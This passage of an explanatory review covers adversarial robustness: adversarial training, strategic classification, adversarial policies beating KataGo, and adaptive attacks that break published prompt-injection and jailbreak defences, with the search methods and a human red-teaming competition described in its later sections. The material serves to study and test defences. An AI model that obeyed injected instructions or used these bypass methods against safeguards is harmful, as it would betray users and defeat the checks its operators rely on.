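Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for the attacker's change to the image. The expression in the middle is the worst-case loss from the first section. The designer commits to the *θ* that makes it smallest, and the attacker then picks the most damaging *δ* from a set *S* of allowed changes, such as slightly altering each pixel. The game is zero-sum because the designer wants the loss to be low and the attacker wants it to be high.

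The researchers attacked each training image by repeatedly nudging its pixels in the direction that raised the loss, then adjusted the model to classify the altered image correctly. This is called adversarial training. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their model for handwritten digits was right 89 percent of the time, and their model for small colour photographs was right 46 percent of the time.

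If the worst change in *S* does little damage, no attacker limited to *S* can do more, whatever their motive. But the researchers had to search for the worst change, and could have missed it. For a handful of images, they repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points and kept finding about the same loss, which is encouraging, although they acknowledge that a rare, much worse change could still exist. The guarantee also covers only changes in *S*, so it doesn't apply to the lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew across digits, which altered some pixels far more than this kind of training allows for.

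In practice, the formula has another problem. A designer wants fewer errors, but an error count jumps from 0 to 1, so a training program can't use it to find a direction in which to improve, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains. Designers therefore substitute a smooth loss for both players. This is reasonable for the defender, because lowering a suitable smooth loss also lowers errors, but less reasonable for the attacker, because the change with the highest smooth loss doesn't always make the model wrong. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, proved that the substitution removes the guarantee of robustness. When they gave the two players different objectives, their models were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training and didn't tend to become less robust late in training.

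### Applicants who only want to get in

In strategic classification, the people whom a system classifies spend money or effort changing their features to get the result they want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example. Parents who own many books tend to have children who do well at school, but if a school used this fact to choose pupils, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread.

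The institution moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with features *x* sees the rule and moves to the features *z* that maximise

*f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*),

where *c* is the cost of the change. The institution's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly, judged by their original features. For some kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. The books are one such case, because going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. The method amounts to finding the right cutoff, allowing for how far applicants will go to reach it. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that there is probably no efficient method.

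Hardt and colleagues object to zero-sum models of this situation because a good student's admission to a good college benefits both sides. (They count the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues as zero-sum, although its payoffs don't sum to zero.) *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) states more precisely that gaming harms the classifier only when the applicant is unqualified. A qualified applicant who games the rule and gets in has been classified correctly.

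Suppose a college scores applicants from 0 to 1, and their true scores are spread evenly over that range. Applicants with a true score of 0.5 or above are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to every applicant. Coaching raises a score without making anyone more qualified, and costs 5 per unit, so nobody will pay to raise their score by more than 0.2.

If the threshold is 0.5, everyone from 0.3 up gets in, and two in seven of those admitted are unqualified. If the college raises the threshold to 0.7, everyone from 0.5 up gets in, and these are exactly the qualified applicants.

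A zero-sum opponent in place of the applicants would want the college to be wrong, and could move any score by up to 0.2 in either direction. At a threshold of 0.7, this opponent leaves the scores between 0.5 and 0.7 alone and lowers those between 0.7 and 0.9, so the college wrongly rejects 40 percent of all applicants. The opponent can cause the same 40 percent of errors at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7. A college that relied on this model would have no reason to prefer 0.7 to the other thresholds in that range, even though 0.7 works perfectly with real applicants, because the model allows for qualified people who lower their own scores to be rejected.

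### What honest applicants pay

Under the perfect threshold, applicants with true scores between 0.5 and 0.7 have to buy coaching to be admitted, even though they already qualify. Someone at 0.69 pays very little, while someone at 0.5 pays the full value of admission. On average, these applicants spend half that value.

| Threshold | Unqualified people admitted, as a share of all applicants | Average spending per qualified applicant |
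|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |

Applicants spend the same total amount at all three thresholds, because those who pay are always the ones less than 0.2 below the threshold. A higher threshold shifts the spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli, Miller and colleagues call the quantity in the last column the social burden: the least that a qualified person must spend to get in, averaged over all qualified people. They proved, for a broad class of costs, that any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary threshold after people respond to it also has a higher social burden. The Stackelberg solution has the greatest accuracy and, among the thresholds worth considering, the greatest burden. Milli and colleagues suggest that many institutions should choose a threshold between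 the ordinary one and the Stackelberg solution. An aid agency, for instance, has to keep false claims low after a disaster, but people in real need may find it very hard to change the data it uses.

A college that can't commit may still end up in between. At a threshold of 0.5, the applicants who have just reached the line by coaching are all unqualified, so a college that reacted to the scores it saw would want to reject them. At 0.6, half of those who have just reached the line are qualified, and the college gains nothing by changing its threshold. In this example, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is a Nash equilibrium. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that the equilibria run from some lower threshold up to the Stackelberg one.

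A lottery can do better than a middle threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers rules that give each applicant a published probability of acceptance. Suppose the chance of admission rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.4 to certainty at 0.6. Coaching that adds 0.1 to a score then raises the chance of admission by at most 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.5. The coaching also costs 0.5, so nobody gains from it. The college misjudges 5 percent of applicants, half as many as with a threshold of 0.6. Qualified applicants lose 0.05 on average, the same as before, but the loss comes from chance rejections instead of spending on coaching. The college would still have to justify rejecting an applicant who had a 95 percent chance of getting in.

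The burden may also fall more heavily on some groups. If coaching costs one group 10 per unit instead of 5, its members can gain only 0.1, and a threshold of 0.7 shuts out those between 0.5 and 0.6, a fifth of the group's qualified applicants. Groups can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the threshold therefore widened the gap in burden between the two groups, whatever the researchers assumed about the cost of raising a score. The size of the gap depended on that cost, which they hadn't measured.

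### Checking one case in five

Instead of raising its threshold, an institution can check whether people are telling the truth. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a false claim if nobody checks it and loses 40 if somebody does. If the defender checks a random share *p* of claims, the attacker's average gain is

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*,

which is zero when *p* is 1/5. At one check in five the attacker has nothing to gain, and anything above that makes an attack a losing bet.

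Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive the general rule that cheating stops when *p* × *Δ* is at least *D*. *D* is what a person gains by cheating instead of taking the best honest option, ignoring the risk of being caught, and *Δ* is how much worse off they are if caught than if they get away with it. In the example, *D* is 10 and *Δ* is 50.

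The promise to check has to be credible. Suppose each check costs the defender 1 and each unchecked attack costs 10. Once attackers have given up, every check looks like a waste of money, so the defender is tempted to stop, and attackers who expect this will come back. In the only equilibrium without commitment, the defender checks one claim in five, one claim in ten is false, and the defender loses 1 per claim on average. A defender who can commit to checking slightly more than one in five pays about 0.2 per claim and faces no attacks. Published rules, an outside auditor, or case-selection software that staff can't overrule can make the promise credible.

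Commitment helps here because the attacker can choose not to attack, which is better for the defender and no worse for the attacker. A zero-sum game has no such outcome. The inbox operator could announce its plan to check email two days in three and would still lose $133 a day, the same as if it had kept the plan secret.

Checks could also help the college's honest applicants. Suppose the college keeps the threshold at 0.5, verifies slightly more than one score in five, and takes away the place of anyone it catches and imposes a penalty of 4. An applicant gains at most 1 by cheating and *Δ* is 5, so nobody cheats. The college makes no mistakes and qualified applicants spend nothing, as long as a check can reliably tell coaching from ability.

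Checks sometimes lead people to improve. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake some assets at a cost of 0.2, with a further loss of *Δ* = 2 if the fake is detected. If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, and the applicant cheats. If it detects 40 percent, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. A lender that verifies assets can also keep using them as evidence, whereas one that relies only on its scoring rule might have to ignore them because they are so easy to fake.

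Since only the product of *p* and *Δ* matters to an attacker, a defender can save money with fewer checks and harsher penalties. One check in 50 is enough to deter an attacker who stands to lose 490 instead of 40. But real checks sometimes accuse honest people, who would then face the harsher penalty too. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts it prefers frequent checks and milder penalties.

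### What each side should see

A defender who checks at random needs attackers to know the policy but not the day's choice. If the defender always checks every fifth claim, attackers will use the other four and gain 10 each time. The operator of the inbox has the same problem. An attacker who could see each morning whether the operator was checking email or web pages would take $267 a day on average, twice as much as before. The operator would then do better to always check email, which limits the loss to $200.

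It is harder to judge whether a scoring rule should be public. Spammers who know a filter's word scores can evade it, so providers don't publish them. But secrecy can backfire when the institution wants some people to respond. If the college sets its threshold at 0.7 and applicants believe it is 0.6, those below 0.6 will buy too little coaching and those between 0.6 and 0.7 will buy none. The college then rejects everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, though all of them are qualified. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies games like this, in which applicants have to estimate a secret rule from whatever data they can get. Hardt and colleagues add that secrets leak, that outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions, and that the law sometimes requires openness.

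Who moves first can also depend on speed. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that changes more slowly becomes the leader. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it. If the provider retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead, and a sensible spammer ignores today's filter and writes messages that will do well against the retrained one. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing program would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

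A provider that retrains quickly may therefore give up the advantage of commitment, though this isn't always a loss. Zrnic and colleagues proved that in one common model, where applicants can change their features but not whether they are qualified, both sides prefer the applicants to lead. One likely reason is that applicants gain less from exaggerating when they know the rule will soon adjust. The result doesn't automatically extend to spammers, who have different options and share fewer interests with the provider.

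### When the payoffs are wrong

All these strategies depend on an estimate of the other side's gains and costs. If coaching costs the college's applicants 4 per unit instead of the estimated 5, they can raise their scores by 0.25, and a threshold of 0.7 admits unqualified people who make up 5 percent of all applicants. If coaching costs 10, the college wrongly rejects 10 percent of all applicants. In this example, fairly large misjudgements of the cost cause moderate errors.

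Inspections can fail more suddenly. If the attacker gains 20 from an unchecked claim instead of 10, checking one claim in five leaves an average profit of 8 per attempt, so an attacker whom the defender expected to deter will attack every time. The defender would need to check one claim in three to remove that profit. A fraudster with a disposable account may have nothing to lose, and then the defender would have to check every claim. This is one reason markets ask for deposits. When attackers differ in what they can lose, the failure is more gradual. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best uniform rate of checking then deters only some cheats, so remaining fraud doesn't prove that the policy is wrong.

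Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave it a rough guess at what it would cost a spammer to change each feature, then simulated spammers whose costs were deliberately different. Their classifier still did better than a support vector machine, even when the spammers changed their reviews only a little. However, no real spammers took part, and the simulated spammers' costs were a distorted version of the assumed ones, so spammers who thought of an entirely new trick would be a harder test.

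Learning from examples can also fail. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) presents a simple family of rules for which strategic responses make reliable learning impossible, even with very simple costs. The paper also investigates conditions under which learning remains possible. Its result means that reliable learning can't be guaranteed in general, but a college may still be able to find a sensible threshold.

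In practice, people learn to game a rule over time. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on exploiting Amazon's recommendations. The researchers suggest that an institution could start with the ordinary threshold and raise it gradually as applicants get better at gaming it.

### Applicants with a language model

Language models could shorten that learning period, because applicants can ask them for advice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. Without access to the scoring rule, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised these people on how to divide their effort among features such as education, computer skills and self-reported years of coding experience. The researchers compared the results with those of theoretical applicants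 who knew something about the rule and calculated their best response.

On average, people who followed the models' advice raised their scores about as much as the theoretical applicants, and in two settings those advised by GPT-5 did better. This was possible because the theoretical applicants chose their best response to a linear approximation of the scoring rule, which may not be the best response to the rule itself. The models also tended to spread effort more evenly across features, so the theory predicted the average result better than it predicted what any one person would do.

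If these results carry over to real applicants, keeping a rule secret protects it less than it used to, at least where the important features are easy to guess. Besides helping people game the rule, the advice improved their actual qualifications about as much as the theory predicted. But the simulated people followed the advice exactly, and the researchers decided how much effort each change would take. Real applicants might ignore the advice to get another degree but follow the advice about coding experience. Detectors of AI-written text raise a similar problem, and *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) models users who respond to them strategically.

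Language models can also be players. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a version of the game without full information or perfect rationality, and illustrates it with the sender and recipient of a targeted phishing email. In one of Zhu's two kinds of equilibrium, each player relies on its own model of how the other will respond. This is probably closer to real phishing than a calculation of perfect responses. It also makes the equilibrium depend on how each player models the other, so a defender who has learned how one language model writes phishing emails may have to start again when attackers switch to another.

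## Does superhuman skill protect a system from exploitation?

A defender who misjudges an attacker's costs or habits can lose badly. A designer might hope to avoid this by building a system so skilled that no opponent can beat it. The board game Go is a good test of this hope because the rules are fixed and everyone knows what the opponent wants. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board.

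Go programs are also far stronger than people. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, was given a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, in three games against KataGo, a leading open-source program. He won two of them, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Yet much weaker players have beaten earlier versions of KataGo with no head start.

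### Practising against a copy

KataGo learns by playing against itself, which is called self-play. For each position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. KataGo uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. This search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns to predict the search's choices. It also learns to predict who won the game. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

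Self-play can leave weaknesses in a real program because the program practises only the positions that come up against its own copy. If neither copy tries a certain odd plan, the program doesn't learn how to answer it. In theory, self-play should remove weaknesses, since the opponent improves along with the program and would exploit any it found. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium.

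Rock-paper-scissors shows how a strategy with a strong record can still have a weakness. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner $1. The equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. If someone instead plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, the best response is always to play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of $0.25 per round. That $0.25 is the rock-heavy strategy's exploitability, which is how much more it loses than equilibrium play would against an opponent who plays a best response.

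Now suppose that most people play scissors half the time and the other two a quarter each.

| Strategy | Average result against most people | Average result against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | $0 | $0 |
| Rock half the time, the others a quarter each | +$0.06 | −$0.25 |
| Always rock | +$0.25 | −$1 |

A ranking based on games against these people would put "always rock" first and the equilibrium strategy last. Simple self-play wouldn't reveal the problem either. A learner that always switches to the best response to its latest version cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but all of them have an exploitability of $1.

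Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability. But a perfect player who took each colour half the time would win at least half its games against any opponent, as long as the rules don't allow ties. If an opponent beats a program much more than half the time, the program falls short of perfect play by at least the excess over half.

### A bad player that beats KataGo

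Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent, which they called an adversary, by having it play against copies of KataGo that had stopped learning. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but didn't use its internal parameters. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, they started with early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

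Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

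The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different attack. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo's network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99 percent. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at that setting. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

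The adversary is a bad Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

The adversary did less well against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that somebody else ran on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play. Other people have used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two more programs.

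KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Its developers had therefore learned little from years of use by strong players about how it would do against someone looking for its mistakes.

### Defences that stopped the last attack

People can quickly learn to beat the ring attack by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Because this fix looked easy, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of teaching it to a program.

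To defend against ring attacks, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions in which such an attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

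Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had trained on such positions for a year. One new adversary used another ring attack. A second found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The developers added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version with a larger, longer ring.

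The researchers also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo reliably beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but lost to the last one and to others that had trained separately. It had also become weaker at ordinary play, and the original KataGo won 66 percent of games against it.

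The third defence was a new type of network. Most Go programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points step by step. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that such a network learns a shortcut for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases. Rings are too rare in self-play to correct it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, the design behind most language models, which can combine information from distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a newly trained adversary still beat it with a ring.

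| Program and attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo, original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| December 2023 KataGo, gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 KataGo, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 KataGo, ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
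| KataGo after nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program, ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The win rates depend heavily on the amount of search. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096, so it would have posed little threat to a KataGo user with a fast computer. The computing power figure in the last row is high because the transformer program had fairly little training and the figure includes the original adversary's training. Training the adversary further to beat the transformer took about three quarters as much computing power as training the transformer itself.

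The defences did make attacks harder, since no adversary matched the original 97 percent at 4,096 visits. Learning to stop known attacks also took less computing power than finding them, by a factor of 18 in the nine-round experiment. But a program that had learned to handle some rings often failed on others that differed in size, in the stones inside them or in the space around them, although these differences hardly matter to a human player.

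### Go programs since the attacks

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In games starting from 24 prepared openings that contained rings, the original adversary won 70 percent against an ordinary network and 24 percent against the mixed one. This is a real improvement against an old attack, but further training might make the adversary effective again. The original adversary had also stopped winning against the 2023 KataGo, then won again after further training.

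KataGo's developers have continued to work on blind spots. An October 2025 update added an optional feature for game analysis. If KataGo finds a move it had missed, it can use that discovery when the user returns to an earlier position. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announced experimental support for training transformers in May, and KataGo released a transformer network that summer. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, credits the new network with much stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

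Better play in complicated fights may well make ring attacks harder. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat had much less training than KataGo's main networks, and they didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. A convincing test would need an adversary trained against the new network.

Some Go networks may be getting both stronger and more fragile. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a small network, posted in September 2025, that its creator seems to have tuned to beat other superhuman programs. According to the page, it may play poorly when it is behind or in unfamiliar positions.

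Agents in other games have similar weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, a newly trained opponent learned to beat the best agent from every two-player training method tested. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in the strategy game StarCraft II, simply retraining agents against an attack did not protect them well.

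### Why poker programs are different

Poker players can't see each other's cards. A player who bets only with strong hands soon reveals them by betting, so good players sometimes have to bluff at random. Designers of poker programs therefore aimed for an equilibrium from the start.

One of their main methods is counterfactual regret minimisation. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player chooses rock, meets paper and loses $1. Scissors would have been $2 better and paper $1 better, and these differences are the regrets. In the next round the player chooses scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3, and keeps adding up the regrets after each round. If both players do this, their average choices over all rounds approach the equilibrium. A poker program makes a similar calculation for every decision in the game.

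This is also self-play, but it accounts for actions that neither copy chose. If an odd plan would have beaten the program, the regret for not using it grows until the other copy tries it. In small games, researchers can also calculate how exploitable the program still is. They usually have to simplify large poker games first, and then the guarantee holds only for the simplified game.

Programs that use this method have beaten professional poker players. It is hard to apply to very large games, but researchers have used a related approach for the board game Stratego, which has a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest trying such methods on Go. Another option is to train against a varied population of opponents, although *DiffFP* (2025) notes that this needs more computing power and brings diminishing returns as the population grows.

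Equilibrium play can also miss chances to profit from an opponent's mistakes. Against people who play scissors too often, the equilibrium strategy earns nothing, while "always rock" earns $0.25 a round. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains partly against deliberately weak players to learn to profit from their mistakes. A program that departs from equilibrium to do this may become exploitable itself. The protection from equilibrium play also depends on the game being two-player and zero-sum, and an agent that deals with several suppliers is not in such a game.

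### How much of this applies to language-model agents?

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness will probably be harder to achieve outside Go. A Go opponent can only make legal moves, and a program that loses a game in training gets a clear signal of failure. An agent that reads email can receive any text, and may never get a signal that it paid a fraudster. Once one attacker has found a method, other people may be able to learn it from examples, as they did with the ring attack.

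Language-model defences show a similar pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agents, rewrites prompt injections until they get past the defence in use. A developer could train a detector on the rewritten injections, but the benchmark would then search for others that the new detector misses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that training the model itself against attackers can lower their success rate substantially, but not to zero.

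Agents may do better than Go programs, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be unusually vulnerable. Language models learn from text by many people, so they may not share the blind spots that come from practising against copies of themselves, though they have other blind spots. A user can also warn a language model in one sentence about a new trick, whereas KataGo needed months of training. But the warning may do little against the next trick, just as training KataGo on one kind of ring did little against another.

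The most important difference is probably what the operator can do to defend the system. The Go adversary needed a great many games against a program that never changed and never refused to play. A company that runs an agent can block suspicious accounts and update the model, but an attacker can still practise on a model that anyone can download. The company can also limit the damage from a mistake, for example by capping payments. In the *AutoDojo* tests, the most robust defences restricted where an agent could get details such as an account number, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. KataGo's developers had no such options, because a Go program has to respond to any legal move and a single blunder can lose the game.

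## Why do defences pass their tests and then fail?

Testing KataGo against only the original ring attack would have suggested that its weakness was gone by May 2023, but a retrained adversary could still exploit it.

Developers of language-model defences have often tested them by running a published collection of attacks against the defended system and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. These attacks stay the same whatever the defence, but an adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

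A good score on a fixed collection of test cases, like the payment filter's 99.9 percent accuracy on random requests, is weak evidence that a defence will hold against someone who searches for its mistakes. The designers may also have built the defence using the same attacks they tested it on.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

Kerckhoffs's principle is that only keys and other easily changed details should have to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". The principle applies to tests as well as threat models. Many defences for language models are public anyway, since their designers describe them in papers and release the code.

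An operator can still keep the details of a filter private, which may slow some attackers. The principle only means that a tester shouldn't count the secrecy as protection, because the result would then depend partly on how long the secret lasts, which the tester can't measure.

### Twelve defences in four families

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this standard to 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce content its developer has forbidden. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

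Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell instructions from data, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the material, and RPO adds automatically optimised text to prevent jailbreaks. Other defences train the model itself on examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that try to detect and block malicious text.

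Defences in the last family rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text probably caused it.

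| Family | Defence | Success rate of an automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 90% |
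| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four filters come from agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's.

### Four ways to search

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch.

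Gradient methods use the model's internal parameters to calculate which small changes to a text would make the desired output more likely. This works well on images, where a pixel can change slightly, but less well on text, where a word can only be swapped for another. Nasr and colleagues found these methods unreliable and used them only on RPO. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr later found that choosing the replacements at random worked about as well as following the gradient (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

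In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker is a language model. It proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. Over many sessions, training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave it the section of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of texts and leaves the attacking model unchanged. One language model rewrites texts from the pool, a second scores the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the best while preserving some variety. The scores separate near misses from hopeless attempts, which a plain yes or no would not do. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times for each scenario.

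The fourth method was to ask people, through a competition described below.

### How the defences failed

Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, which provides a fixed attack and a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, travel and office chat. They report that the fixed attack succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

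The 1 percent figure comes from Spotlighting on a single model, MetaSecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28 percent of the time with Spotlighting and 30 percent without it. A defence can therefore appear effective because the model already resists the attack used to test it. In a clearer example from *AutoDojo*, the same fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence added to that model would have seemed to work.

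The trained models had learned to resist particular kinds of attack, but the attacker found others, which often imitated messages from the system's developer. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection. Mądry and colleagues had better results because they searched for new alterations throughout training.

Texts that got past the filters often read like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block harmless messages. With either PIGuard or Protect AI, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro already completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 percent without a defence.

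Data Sentinel's designers trained it with a minimax method, against simulated attackers who adapted to evade it. The new attacker evaded it by leaving the secret word alone and redefining the task. As with image classifiers, planning for the worst case helps only if the plan covers the attack actually used.

The results for MELON give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps a defence. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about how MELON worked. With full details of the design, it succeeded 95 percent of the time by finding texts that affected the agent differently in the two runs. Secrecy reduced the success rate, but most attacks still succeeded.

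### A competition with 500 attackers

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. Participants could see the user's task and watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so people kept refining attacks that already worked.

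At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. This comparison favours the people, because a crowd attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios on their own, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

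Most individual submissions failed. When the agent used GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of submissions worked, depending on how much reasoning the model did. This average alone would make the agent look very safe, even though somebody had broken it.

### What the twelve results leave open

Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks and definitions of success differ, and they chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence. The attack success rates of 100 percent against Circuit Breakers and 71 percent against PIGuard therefore don't show that PIGuard is the better defence.

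Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Even so, GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. The search succeeded against it 75 percent of the time without a defence and between 47 and 81 percent with one. They believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but didn't test this.

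They left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Defences outside the model may well be stronger. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a check in ordinary program code was the only one of nine configurations to survive an adaptive attacker.

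### Web agents and misleading pop-ups

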